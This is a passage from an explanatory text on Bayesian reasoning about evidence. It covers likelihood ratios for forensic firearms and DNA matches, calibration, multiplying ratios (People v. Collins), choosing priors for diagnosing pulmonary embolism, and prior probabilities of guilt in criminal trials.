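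### How to count "inconclusive"

An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not made a false identification, but has not given the right answer either. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, gave 228 examiners a total of 1,811 comparisons. Of the 900 pairs from different guns, examiners correctly eliminated 572, wrongly identified 5 and called 323 inconclusive. The false positive rate depends on what one does with the 323:

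| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5 / 577 | 0.9% |
| Include them, but not as errors | 5 / 900 | 0.6% |
| Count them as errors | 328 / 900 | 36% |

In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, compares an inconclusive answer to a student failing to answer an exam question. Guyll and colleagues reply that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" asserts nothing about the source, so the answer can be neither right nor wrong.

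Bayes' rule can be applied without settling this, because "inconclusive" is a third possible finding with its own likelihood ratio. Examiners gave it for 6.5 per cent of the pairs from the same gun and 35.9 per cent of the pairs from different guns, so the ratio is 0.18. The ratio for an identification was about 177. An inconclusive answer in this study was therefore evidence that the cartridge cases came from different guns. If the odds were even beforehand, it would lower the probability that they came from the same gun from 50 to 15 per cent. Guyll and colleagues recommend that prosecutors disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

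The make of gun mattered here too. Examiners identified 99.3 per cent of the matching pairs from HiPoint pistols, which leave many marks, but only 87.4 per cent of those from Berettas, which leave fewer. An inconclusive answer multiplied the odds that a pair came from different guns by 56 for HiPoints and by 3 for Berettas.

The method assumes that examiners use "inconclusive" the same way in studies and in real cases. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped test samples into its examiners' normal work. A 2025 analysis described by Undark found that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5 per cent more likely to answer "inconclusive". Only a few examiners took part, critics dispute the comparison with national studies, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper.

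Even a small change in examiners' behaviour could greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose that in real cases, examiners would wrongly identify 16 of the 323 pairs that they called inconclusive in the study by Guyll and colleagues. False identifications would rise from 5 to 21, and the likelihood ratio of an identification would fall from 177 to about 40. The statisticians' review *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) concludes that the flaws in all these studies leave examiners' error rates unknown. On that view, the ratio of 177 describes how examiners performed in one study, and a court has little basis for applying it to a case.

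### Why laboratory error caps the value of a match

A random match probability can be far smaller than any error rate. Suppose a DNA profile has a random match probability, g, of 1 in a billion, and the laboratory has a false positive rate, e, of 1 in 1,000. This is the probability that it reports a match between profiles that really differ, for example because somebody mixed up two samples. If the suspect is not the source, a reported match can come from either coincidence or error. Assuming that the laboratory always reports a true match,

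Likelihood ratio = 1 / [g + (1 − g)e] = 1 / (0.000000001 + 0.001) = about 1,000

The random match probability hardly affects the likelihood ratio, which would still be about 1,000 even if that probability were 1 in a trillion. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a ratio of a billion would give a posterior probability of 99.999 per cent, but a ratio of 1,000 gives only 9 per cent.

Testing again can raise the cap. If a second laboratory tests a fresh sample and its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, the probability that both report a false match is 1 in a million, and the likelihood ratio rises to about a million. Retesting a sample that somebody has already mislabelled or contaminated would not help.

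Firearms evidence has a similar cap. Aggadi and colleagues mention statistical comparisons of the marks on bullets and cartridge cases that gave likelihood ratios from 10,000 to 10 billion. Their own figures are much lower because they measure the strength of an examiner's judgement about the marks, taking the examiner's mistakes into account.

### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

In 2017, Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, objected to the idea that an expert should supply a likelihood ratio for jurors to combine with their own prior odds. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, restate the objection with equations. For a juror, Bayes' rule is

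Juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × juror's likelihood ratio

The expert has a separate equation with the expert's own odds and ratio. Lund and Iyer object to a hybrid of the two:

Juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

If probabilities are degrees of belief, Bayes' rule does not require one person to adopt another's likelihoods. A juror should treat the expert's likelihood ratio as new evidence, and ask how probable it is that this expert would report this ratio if the defendant left the trace, and how probable if he did not.

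Eleven forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018), calling the objection a straw man. They agree that jurors must assign their own likelihood ratio, and say that to their knowledge "no one has ever suggested this swap". In practice, the expert explains the ratio, lawyers cross-examine the expert, and the jury may accept, reject or modify it. They also deny that there is a "true" ratio from which the expert's might deviate, since each ratio reflects what the person assigning it knows. They worry that the objection will lead courts back to unqualified statements that two samples match, which hide the same uncertainties.

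Lund and Iyer answered with quotations. In 1992, for example, Bernard Robertson and Tony Vignaux wrote that an expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson was also one of the eleven who signed the reply. Such a sentence does invite jurors to use the expert's number, even if its speaker assumes they will first decide whether to trust it. Both sides therefore agree on the principle but disagree about what the expert should give the court. Gittelson and colleagues want a likelihood ratio with an explanation of its basis, whereas Lund and Iyer emphasize data about how the expert's method has performed.

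In *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, Lund and Iyer (2024) describe how a juror could use validation data. They object to asking only whether a method "has been validated", because a yes-or-no answer leaves out how many tests there were, under what conditions and with what results.

An invented example shows why these details matter. An expert reports a likelihood ratio of 1 million. The juror learns that the method gives a ratio this high for 90 per cent of samples from the same source, and how often it has done so for samples from different sources. If the juror began by treating every possible false positive rate as equally probable, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) for another false result after k false results in n tests. The juror's own likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by this probability:

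| Tests on samples from different sources | False results | Juror's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 100 | 0 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 300 |

The expert reports 1 million in every row. A juror with other reasons to trust the method, such as a well-tested theory behind it, could start with a lower expected error rate and reach a higher ratio.

### Checking whether the ratios are right

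Scientists can also use data of this kind to check whether a method's likelihood ratios are calibrated, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. They run the method on many pairs of known origin. A calibrated method should give a ratio of 100 one hundred times as often for pairs from the same source as for pairs from different sources. So at most 1 in 100 different-source pairs should get a ratio of 100 or more, and at most 1 in a million should get a ratio of 1 million or more. If 2 of 1,000 different-source pairs get a ratio of 1 million, the method's ratios are almost certainly too high.

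A common overall measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for pairs from the same source + average of log₂(1 + LR) for pairs from different sources]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the method gives each pair. Lower values of Cllr are better. A ratio of 100 receives a penalty of 0.014 if the samples have the same source but 6.7 if they do not, so the penalty for a confident mistake is severe. A method that always gives a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1 and is perfectly calibrated but useless, so calibration alone is not enough to make a method useful.

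Vergeer reports that earlier models of glass measurements started with a Cllr of about 1, no better than this useless method, because the measurements did not follow the bell-shaped distributions that the models assumed. Transforming the data lowered it to 0.15. Poor calibration can also be reduced by adjusting the ratios afterwards, using pairs of known origin. A system with this adjustment reached a Cllr of 0.021 on similar glass data. The adjusted ratio is more accurate, but it is no longer simply similarity divided by typicality. Vergeer instead trained the model to minimise Cllr directly. This improved on comparable unadjusted models by a factor of 4.5 on average, although the best existing system still did better by a factor of 1.5.

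Very large likelihood ratios are hard to check. Vergeer's test set of 351 panes contains about 61,000 pairs from different sources. If a method gave none of these pairs a ratio of a billion, its ratios of a billion could still be wrong, because a method that exaggerated them a thousandfold would probably also give none.

### When ratios may be multiplied

For two findings, E₁ and E₂, the probability of both under an explanation H is

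P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

The combined likelihood ratio is therefore the ratio for the first finding times the ratio for the second, given the first. One may multiply the two separate ratios if the findings are conditionally independent under each explanation, even if they are not independent overall. Two good tests for a disease will often agree because both detect it, and one may still multiply their ratios. The problem arises when they also tend to agree among people who all have the disease, or among people who all do not.

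The same condition applies to multiplying the frequencies of several features to get one random match probability. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) is the classic example of doing this without justification. In 1964, somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail, and one saw her leave in a yellow car with a Black driver who had a beard and a moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple who broadly fitted the description. At their trial, a mathematics instructor explained how to multiply probabilities, and the prosecutor supplied the figures:

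| Feature | Prosecutor's probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| All six, multiplied | 1 in 12 million |

The jury convicted both, but the court overturned Malcolm's conviction on appeal. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the features were independent. The judges pointed out that most men with beards also have moustaches. If all of them do, the moustache adds no information, and the product is 1 in 3 million. Squaring the cot-death rate in the Sally Clark case was the same kind of mistake.

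The prosecutor also treated 1 in 12 million as the probability that the couple were innocent. Suppose that 12 million other couples could have committed the robbery, all equally likely beforehand. The island formula then gives a 50 per cent probability that the Collinses did it, or 20 per cent if the correct frequency is 1 in 3 million. The court's figure of about 41 per cent is only the probability that at least one other couple had the same features, given that one couple did. All these figures leave out the other evidence against the couple and the possibility that the witnesses were mistaken. The court also doubted that anyone could define the relevant population, because nobody could say which cars and people might have been there.

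The Supreme Court of California, which had also decided *Collins*, accepted multiplication for DNA in *People v. Soto* (1999), holding that population geneticists generally accepted the method for calculating the frequency of a DNA profile. The difference from *Collins* is that geneticists can measure how common each marker is and check whether markers occur independently.

### Two tests with the same weakness

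Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of the patients at a clinic. Two tests for it each have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. One positive result raises the probability of disease from 10 to 50 per cent. If the tests' errors are independent, a second positive result raises it to 90 per cent.

Now suppose that 6 per cent of patients, whether or not they have the disease, carry an antibody that makes both tests positive. The tests' errors are otherwise independent, and their overall accuracy is the same as before. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have the disease, and about 810 of them test positive twice. Of the 9,000 without it, 540 carry the antibody and test positive twice, and another 15 do so by chance. The probability of disease after two positive results is 810 / (810 + 555), or 59 per cent. Given the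 first positive result, the second has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, compared with 9 if it were the only test.

Studying each test separately would not reveal this, so researchers have to give both tests to the same people and count how often the tests fail together. In forensic science, they can use such data to combine related results. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) used several computer systems to judge whether two blog posts had the same author. Some counted commas or common words, while others used language models. Because all the systems examined the same texts, multiplying their likelihood ratios could count the same similarity more than once. The researchers instead combined them with logistic regression, a statistical method that used pairs of known authorship to set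 the weight of each system. The best combination had a Cllr of 0.325.

A Bayesian network records this kind of dependence in a diagram. Each uncertain fact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the first. In the medical example, "disease" and "antibody" each have arrows to both tests. A table for each test gives the probability of a positive result for every combination of disease and antibody. There is no arrow between the tests, so they are conditionally independent given both the disease and the antibody, but not given the disease alone. A computer can apply Bayes' rule to whatever the doctor has found out. After two positive results, the network gives a 59 per cent probability of disease. If a blood test then shows that the patient does not have the antibody, the probability rises to 98 per cent. If the patient does have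 it, the probability returns to 10 per cent, because both tests would have been positive anyway. Lawyers and statisticians have built much larger networks for whole criminal cases, but each missing arrow is an assumption of independence that somebody has to justify.

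## How should the prior be chosen for a patient?

In the mammography exercise, the prior was the prevalence of breast cancer in the patient's age group. Prevalence suits screening because the clinic invites women by age and sex and usually knows little else that distinguishes them. A patient with symptoms needs a higher prior, because people with the disease are more likely than others to have those symptoms and see a doctor about them.

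In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) used published research to estimate priors for patients with and without symptoms. A 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or risk factors has a 0.2 to 0.3 per cent probability of breast cancer. A 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough, worsening breathlessness and faint breath sounds in one part of the chest has a 25 to 42 per cent probability of pneumonia.

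It is easier to base the prior on how often patients with a similar complaint turn out to have the disease than on how common the disease is in the general population. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people of the smoker's age have pneumonia on a given day. If her doctor used that as the prior, a positive chest X-ray, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, would raise the probability to only 0.3 per cent. With the priors that Morgan and colleagues give, the same X-ray raises it to between 46 and 65 per cent. The doctor could start from 1 in 1,000 and treat the symptoms as evidence, but they would need a likelihood ratio of about 500 to raise the probability to one third. That ratio is hard to measure, because researchers would have to count the people without pneumonia who have the same symptoms and stay at home.

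The patient's history and the examination then raise or lower that figure. Soltani, Saeidifard and colleagues (2016), in *Correlation between clinicians-assigned weights to findings and their diagnostic odd ratio*, list likelihood ratios for signs of heart failure. If a breathless patient has a prior of 25 per cent (an invented figure), single findings change it as follows:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio if present | Likelihood ratio if absent | Probability if present | Probability if absent |
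|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness on exertion | 1.3 | 0.48 | 30% | 14% |
| Previous heart failure | 5.8 | 0.45 | 66% | 13% |
| Swollen neck veins | 5.1 | 0.66 | 63% | 18% |
| Third heart sound | 11 | 0.88 | 79% | 23% |

A third heart sound is strong evidence of heart failure, but only 13 per cent of patients with heart failure have one, so its absence is weak evidence against the diagnosis. Most patients with heart failure are breathless on exertion, but so are most patients without it, so the absence of breathlessness is stronger evidence than its presence.

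### One patient in several groups

A pulmonary embolism is a blockage in an artery of the lungs, usually caused by a blood clot from the legs. Its most common symptoms, breathlessness and chest pain, have many other causes. Fewer than 10 per cent of the patients doctors evaluate for an embolism have one, according to the American guideline on the condition by Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026).

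Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department out of breath, and her doctor suspects an embolism. She had one eight years ago. Stals, Takada and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Efficiency of Diagnostic Strategies for Ruling Out Pulmonary Embolism*, bring together studies of several groups to which she belongs:

| Group, all with a suspected embolism | Patients in the study | Share with a clot |
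|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 2,017 | 7.4% |
| Outpatients aged 60 or over | 294 | 28% |
| Patients who have had an embolism before | 279 | 41% |

All three descriptions fit her, and each gives a different prior. This is the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different disease rates, and knowing the rates is not enough to choose between the groups. Even the group "outpatients with a suspected embolism" has no single rate. In the other studies of outpatients of all ages, the share with a clot ranged from 13 to 27 per cent, partly because some doctors suspect an embolism more readily than others.

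### Narrow groups, statistical models and judgement

A common answer is to take the prior from the narrowest group with adequate data, because that uses more of what the doctor knows about the patient. But narrow groups often contain few patients. *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms* examines 188 patients with a previous clot. One method of ruling out an embolism would have cleared 80 of them without a scan, but two of those 80 had an embolism. That is 2.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7 per cent, so the true risk could be quite low or worryingly high. Restricting the group to women of 70 would leave even fewer patients. There may also be no single narrowest group. A doctor might have figures for 70-year-olds and for people with a previous embolism, but none for 70-year-olds with a previous embolism.

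A statistical model gets round the shortage by estimating the effect of each characteristic from everyone who has it. For pulmonary embolism, van Es, Takada and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism*, built a model from 28,305 patients in 16 studies. It calculates an individual probability from the patient's age, sex, medical history, signs of a clot and D-dimer level. (D-dimer is a fragment that dissolving clots release into the blood.)

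A model may not fit a new hospital. On average, the number of clots in the studies was 0.99 times the number predicted, but in a new setting the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.79. If the model gave a hospital's patients an average probability of 10 per cent, the share who actually had clots could be anywhere from 5.5 to 18 per cent. A model also does not remove the reference class problem entirely, because the researchers still had to choose which characteristics to include. They left out oxygen levels and oestrogen use because too many of the studies had not recorded them.

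The doctor can also use informed judgement, which can include details that no study recorded. Van Maanen, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physicians' intuitive risk estimation in the diagnostic management*, analysed 20,770 patients whose doctors had noted whether an embolism was the most likely diagnosis. When the doctors thought it was, 28.8 per cent of patients had one, compared with 9.1 per cent when they did not. But judgement varies between studies. In one, patients in the first group were only 1.5 times as likely as the others to have an embolism, while in another they were 7.7 times as likely. Doctors also tend to set priors too high, as Morgan and colleagues found.

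### From a clinical score to a probability

A clinical score combines judgement with data. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, which Creager and colleagues include in their guideline, adds up these points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a leg | 3 |
| Embolism more likely than other diagnoses | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 beats a minute | 1.5 |
| Surgery in the past four weeks, or at least three days of immobility | 1.5 |
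| Previous clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Cancer | 1 |

In the simpler version of the score, an embolism is "likely" above 4 points and "unlikely" otherwise. Suppose the 70-year-old has a heart rate of 110 and her doctor thinks a chest infection is more likely than an embolism. She gets 1.5 points for her heart rate and 1.5 for the previous embolism. Her total is 3, so an embolism is "unlikely".

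Researchers turn this category into a probability by calculating the share of its patients who had an embolism. *Evaluation of the modified Wells score in predicting venous thromboembolic disease* reports that, in studies by Wells and colleagues, 5 to 8 per cent of patients rated "unlikely" and 39 to 41 per cent of those rated "likely" had an embolism. *Assessment of the Utilization of Validated Diagnostic Predictive Tools and D-Dimer* found that, at a New York hospital where two reviewers scored each patient, 10.1 per cent of patients whom both rated "unlikely" and 29.4 per cent of those whom both rated "likely" had an embolism.

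The next step is a D-dimer test. Across many studies, its sensitivity is about 97 per cent and its specificity about 41 per cent. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.97 / 0.59, or 1.6, and a negative result has one of 0.03 / 0.41, or 0.073. With the New York prior for "unlikely", a negative result gives

Posterior odds = (0.101 / 0.899) × 0.073 = 0.0082

which is a probability of 0.8 per cent. Out of 1,000 such patients, 101 have an embolism and the test misses 3 of them, while 369 of the 899 without one also test negative. The other priors give these results:

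| Wells category | Prior | After a negative D-dimer | After a positive D-dimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (Wells, upper figure) | 8% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Unlikely (New York) | 10.1% | 0.8% | 16% |
| Likely (New York) | 29.4% | 3.0% | 41% |
| Likely (Wells, middle figure) | 40% | 4.7% | 52% |

The prior still depends heavily on the doctor's judgement. If the doctor had thought an embolism more likely than an infection, the patient's score would have been 6 instead of 3. Her prior would have been 29.4 per cent instead of 10.1 per cent in the New York figures, and about 40 per cent instead of 8 per cent or less in those from Wells and colleagues. The two New York reviewers disagreed about the Wells category of 24 per cent of patients, but agreed on the revised Geneva score, which has no item for the doctor's opinion.

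The test may also be less accurate than the calculation assumes. Of 122 patients in New York whom both reviewers rated "unlikely" and whose D-dimer was below the standard threshold, five had an embolism, which is 4.1 per cent rather than 0.8 per cent. Three of the five, however, had clots only in small branches of the arteries. *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments* found a sensitivity of only 87.4 per cent in 1,316 patients. Its other figures imply a specificity of about 43 per cent, so a negative result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.29 and lower a 10.1 per cent prior only to 3.2 per cent.

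### Counting a symptom twice

A doctor who has used a symptom to set the prior should not use it again as evidence. Suppose a patient with a 25 per cent probability of heart failure says that her legs are swollen. Soltani and colleagues give this symptom a likelihood ratio of 2.1, so the doctor raises the probability to 41 per cent. The doctor then sees the swelling on examination and applies the ratio of 2.3 for that finding, which gives 62 per cent but counts the same swelling twice. The examination mostly confirms what the patient has already said, so the correct probability is probably not far above the 43 per cent that the examination finding would give by itself.

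The mistake is harder to notice when a published figure already includes the finding. The 41 per cent rate is for patients with a previous embolism, so the 70-year-old's doctor should not raise it further because she has had one. Similarly, the model by van Es and colleagues includes the D-dimer level, so its output is already a posterior for that test. Applying the test's likelihood ratio to it would count the test result twice.

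The items of the Wells score overlap too. Van Maanen and colleagues found that patients whose doctors favoured an embolism were more likely to have cancer, recent surgery, signs of a clot in the leg or a previous clot, all of which add separate points to the score. A score can allow for this overlap if researchers estimate the weights of all the items together, so that each weight reflects only what the item adds to the rest. But a doctor who then raises the probability because the patient's heart is racing counts the heart rate twice.

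### Why equal priors are not neutral

Giving every diagnosis on the list the same prior makes the priors depend on how somebody wrote the list, though it may seem fair when the doctor has no good figures. Philosophers call this approach the principle of indifference.

Suppose a doctor lists two diagnoses for a breathless patient, embolism and pneumonia, and gives each a prior of 1/2. Another doctor divides pneumonia into bacterial and viral, and gives each of the three diagnoses 1/3. The probability of an embolism has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither doctor has learned anything more about the patient. If the list had ten types of pneumonia, equal priors would give embolism a probability of only 1/11.

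The difference remains after the evidence is considered. If a finding is four times as probable with an embolism as with any kind of pneumonia, it raises the probability of an embolism to 80 per cent with the shorter list and 67 per cent with the longer one.

The second doctor could instead divide pneumonia's 1/2 between its two types, giving each 1/4. This keeps the prior for an embolism at 1/2, but it assumes that "embolism or pneumonia" was the right list. Giving each disease the same prior as its absence does not help either, because an embolism, pneumonia and heart failure would each get 1/2. If the patient can have only one of them, the three probabilities add up to an impossible 1.5.

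Equal priors are reasonable when there is a positive reason to think the explanations equally probable, as on the island where the police arrested somebody at random. Not knowing which diagnosis is more common does not justify equal priors. Doctors also usually know something about how common the diagnoses are, for example that most patients with a suspected embolism do not have one.

### How precise does the prior need to be?

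A doctor needs the prior only to decide what to do, so a rough figure is often enough. Let B be the benefit of treating somebody who has the disease, H the harm of treating somebody who does not, and p the probability of disease. Treatment does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 per cent. The doctor should then treat the patient whether the probability is 20 or 60 per cent, and does not need to know which figure is correct unless a further test could bring the probability below 10 per cent.

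The same reasoning applies to the choice between scanning a patient and sending them home. Scans expose patients to radiation, so doctors accept a small risk of missing an embolism. Creager and colleagues put the accepted risk at 2 per cent. By the formula, this would be the right threshold if a scan helped a patient with an embolism 49 times as much as it harmed a patient without one.

With a likelihood ratio of 0.073, a negative D-dimer brings the probability below 2 per cent if the prior was below about 22 per cent. The prior therefore needs to be precise only when it is near 22 per cent. After a negative result, a patient whose prior was 5 or 15 per cent can go home, while one whose prior was 30 or 60 per cent needs a scan.

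For the 70-year-old, the three groups give these results:

| Prior | After a negative D-dimer | Decision at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 0.6% | No scan |
| 28% | 2.8% | Scan |
| 41% | 4.8% | Scan |

Her doctor therefore has to decide whether 7.4 per cent is too low for her, but doesn't need to decide whether 28 or 41 per cent is more accurate. Stals and colleagues give the accepted risk as 2 to 3 per cent, and at 3 per cent the middle row would change to "no scan".

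The cut-off for the prior also depends on the accuracy of the test. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* assumes a likelihood ratio of 0.01 for a negative D-dimer and an accepted risk of 1.9 per cent, which puts the cut-off at about 65 per cent. With the ratio of 0.29 from the emergency departments, the cut-off would be about 7 per cent.

Creager and colleagues recommend relying on a negative result whenever the prior is below 50 per cent. They cite studies in which this approach missed fewer than 2 per cent of patients, but that figure is an average over all patients with priors below 50 per cent. With a likelihood ratio of 0.073, a patient whose prior was just under 50 per cent would still have almost a 7 per cent probability of an embolism after a negative result. For many patients, a better estimate of the test's accuracy could affect the decision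 as much as a better estimate of the prior.

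## What prior should a court start from?

A doctor can take a prior from earlier patients for whom a scan or a biopsy settled the diagnosis. Courts have no such records, because nobody routinely checks afterwards which defendants were guilty. Jurors must also presume that the defendant is innocent, and scholars disagree about whether this limits the prior. Those who think it does have proposed priors ranging from 1 in 2 to 1 in several billion.

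### Zero and the conviction rate

*Defining the dreaded 'prior probability of guilt'* (2019) points out that no evidence could overturn a prior of zero, which is the most literal way to turn "innocent until proven guilty" into a number. The prior odds of guilt would be 0 to 1, and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. By contrast, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a trillion would raise a prior of 1 in 8 billion to 99.2 per cent.

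Using the conviction rate of past defendants as the prior errs in the other direction. Dutch courts found the defendant guilty in 90 per cent of cases in 2021 (van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt*). A prior of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Scholars often take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 2 would be enough to convict. With this prior, if the culprit was known to be left-handed, as about one person in ten is, a left-handed defendant would have a 98.9 per cent probability of guilt without any other evidence.

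A court that starts from this prior also counts evidence twice, because it hears much of the same evidence that prosecutors used to decide whom to charge. Suppose the case rests on an eyewitness identification with a likelihood ratio of 50. With a prior of 0.01, the identification raises the probability of guilt to 34 per cent. Jurors who start from 0.90 because the defendant is on trial, and then apply the ratio of 50, get 99.8 per cent. They have used the identification twice, because it was the reason for the trial.

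Christian Dahlman notes in *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence* (2016) that, on a purely factual view, the prosecutors' decision to charge the defendant must count as evidence. Excluding it is therefore partly a legal choice. But if the court hears everything the prosecutors knew, that decision adds little.

### One over the number of possible culprits

In 1977, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a prior of 1 divided by the population of the country where the crime took place. This treats the country like the island in the earlier example, where everyone is equally likely to be the culprit before the court considers any evidence. For the Netherlands, with 17 million people, the prior is 1 in 17 million. Reaching a probability of 0.95 then requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 323 million.

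A court can start from the whole population, even though it includes babies, prisoners and people who were hundreds of kilometres away, if it then treats facts such as the defendant's age and whereabouts as evidence. Suppose only 1,700 people could have reached the scene in time. Learning that the defendant was one of them raises the probability from 1 in 17 million to 1 in 1,700. The low prior is unfair to the prosecution only if the court leaves out ordinary facts like this because nobody presented them as evidence.

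The choice of country is harder to defend, because the culprit could be a visitor. Using the world's 8 billion people avoids the problem, but the evidence would then need a likelihood ratio of 152 billion.

Dividing by the number of possible culprits also assumes that somebody committed a crime. *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (Hampson, 2026) describes a 2019 Swedish case in which prosecutors charged an influencer with murdering his girlfriend, who was found dead in a bathtub. Suicide is much more common than homicide in Sweden, so the court also needed a prior for whether anyone had killed her. The first court convicted him, but the appeal court overturned the verdict.

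### The opportunity prior

Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2017), in *The Opportunity Prior*, count only the people who could have been at the scene. They first define the crime scene as an area and a period within which the crime certainly took place. They then extend it just far enough to include the closest place and time at which the suspect was certainly present. If n people were at the crime scene and N people were in the extended area, including the suspect in N, then

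P(suspect was at the scene) = n/N

P(guilty | suspect was at the scene) = 1/n

P(guilty) = (n/N) × (1/n) = 1/N

Suppose somebody stabbed a man in a park, and a camera had recorded the suspect at a bus stop 500 metres away ten minutes earlier. About 200 people were close enough to have reached the park, and four were there. The prior probability that the suspect was in the park is 4/200, or 2 per cent, and the prior probability that he was the attacker is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. If reliable evidence then shows that he was one of the four, the probability that he was the attacker rises to 25 per cent. The number of people at the scene doesn't affect the prior probability of guilt, but it matters once there is evidence about who was there.

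The method works only for a crime that one person committed against another at a known place and time. Somebody also has to estimate the numbers. If 2,000 people could have reached the park rather than 200, the prior is ten times too high. Because the camera recording was used to set the prior, the prosecution cannot present the suspect's presence at the bus stop as further evidence. The method also gives all 200 people the same prior, although some may be small children and one may be an enemy of the victim.

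In some cases, nobody disputes that the suspect was at the scene. In 2011, a woman was killed while walking with her husband in a quiet recreational area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. A court convicted the husband, and on appeal the defence presented evidence about another man who had committed similar murders in the area. Because the husband had certainly been there, *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018) bases his prior probability of being the killer on how many other people were in the wood. With four others, his prior would be 20 per cent, and with 49 it would be 2 per cent.

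### The same prior in every trial

Dahlman, one of the four people who proposed the opportunity prior, has also suggested that the law set a fixed prior of 1 in 100 for every trial. Reaching a probability of 0.95 would then require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,881, whether the crime took place in a village or a city. Unlike the previous two methods, this one does not assume that there was a crime.

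Dahlman and Kolflaath (2024), in *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior, and Bizarre Consequences*, defend a fixed prior because it treats defendants equally. If each judge chose the area whose population sets the prior, one might count the people in a street and another those in a whole borough, so the first might convict and the second acquit on the same evidence. Dahlman and Kolflaath accept that a fixed prior ignores the judge's knowledge of the world, but consider it the least problematic solution so far.

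The figure of 1 in 100 is still arbitrary. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the evidence would have to be about ten times as strong to reach the same posterior probability. Fixing the prior by law would stop it varying between judges, but would not show that the chosen figure was right.

### Should the prior depend on context?

Meester and Stevens argue in *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court* (2024) that courts need a prior, although attempts to give it a number generally fail. They think the prior should reflect the context of the case. For example, a suspect in a small village would have a higher prior than one in a large city, where there are more possible culprits.

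Dahlman and Kolflaath quote their main example against a fixed prior. A partial DNA profile has a likelihood ratio of 2,000 for the suspect rather than an unknown, unrelated person. The suspect says he was at home alone, and there is no other evidence. With a prior of 1 in 100, the calculation is

Posterior odds = (1/99) × 2,000 = 20.2

which is a probability of 95.3 per cent. But about 8,500 people in the Netherlands share the profile, and many of them would have no alibi either. The same calculation would give each of them a 95.3 per cent probability of having committed a crime that only one person committed. With a prior of 1 in 17 million, each would have a probability of about 0.012 per cent.

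Dahlman and Kolflaath reply that a prior based on context has the same problem. They multiply this last probability by 9,000 people and get 106 per cent, which is also impossible. The excess comes only from rounding 8,500 people up to 9,000, and with 8,500 the total is 100 per cent.

In their next, more serious example, the likelihood ratio is 350 million, so a Dutch suspect with a prior of 1 in 17 million has a 95.4 per cent probability of guilt. But about 23 people in the world would match, including two in Europe. If the other European match lives outside the Netherlands, a prior based on Europe's 740 million people gives that person a 32 per cent probability of guilt. The two probabilities add up to 127 per cent.

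This happens because the first calculation assumes that the culprit is certainly Dutch, while the second assumes that every European is equally likely to be guilty. A court could avoid the contradiction by dividing a single prior among everyone in the world, for example 90 per cent among the Dutch and 10 per cent among everybody else. The Dutch suspect would then have a 94.9 per cent probability of guilt, leaving 5.1 per cent for all other possible culprits combined. The 90 per cent is still a judgement, so Dahlman and Kolflaath's complaint about arbitrary choices still applies.

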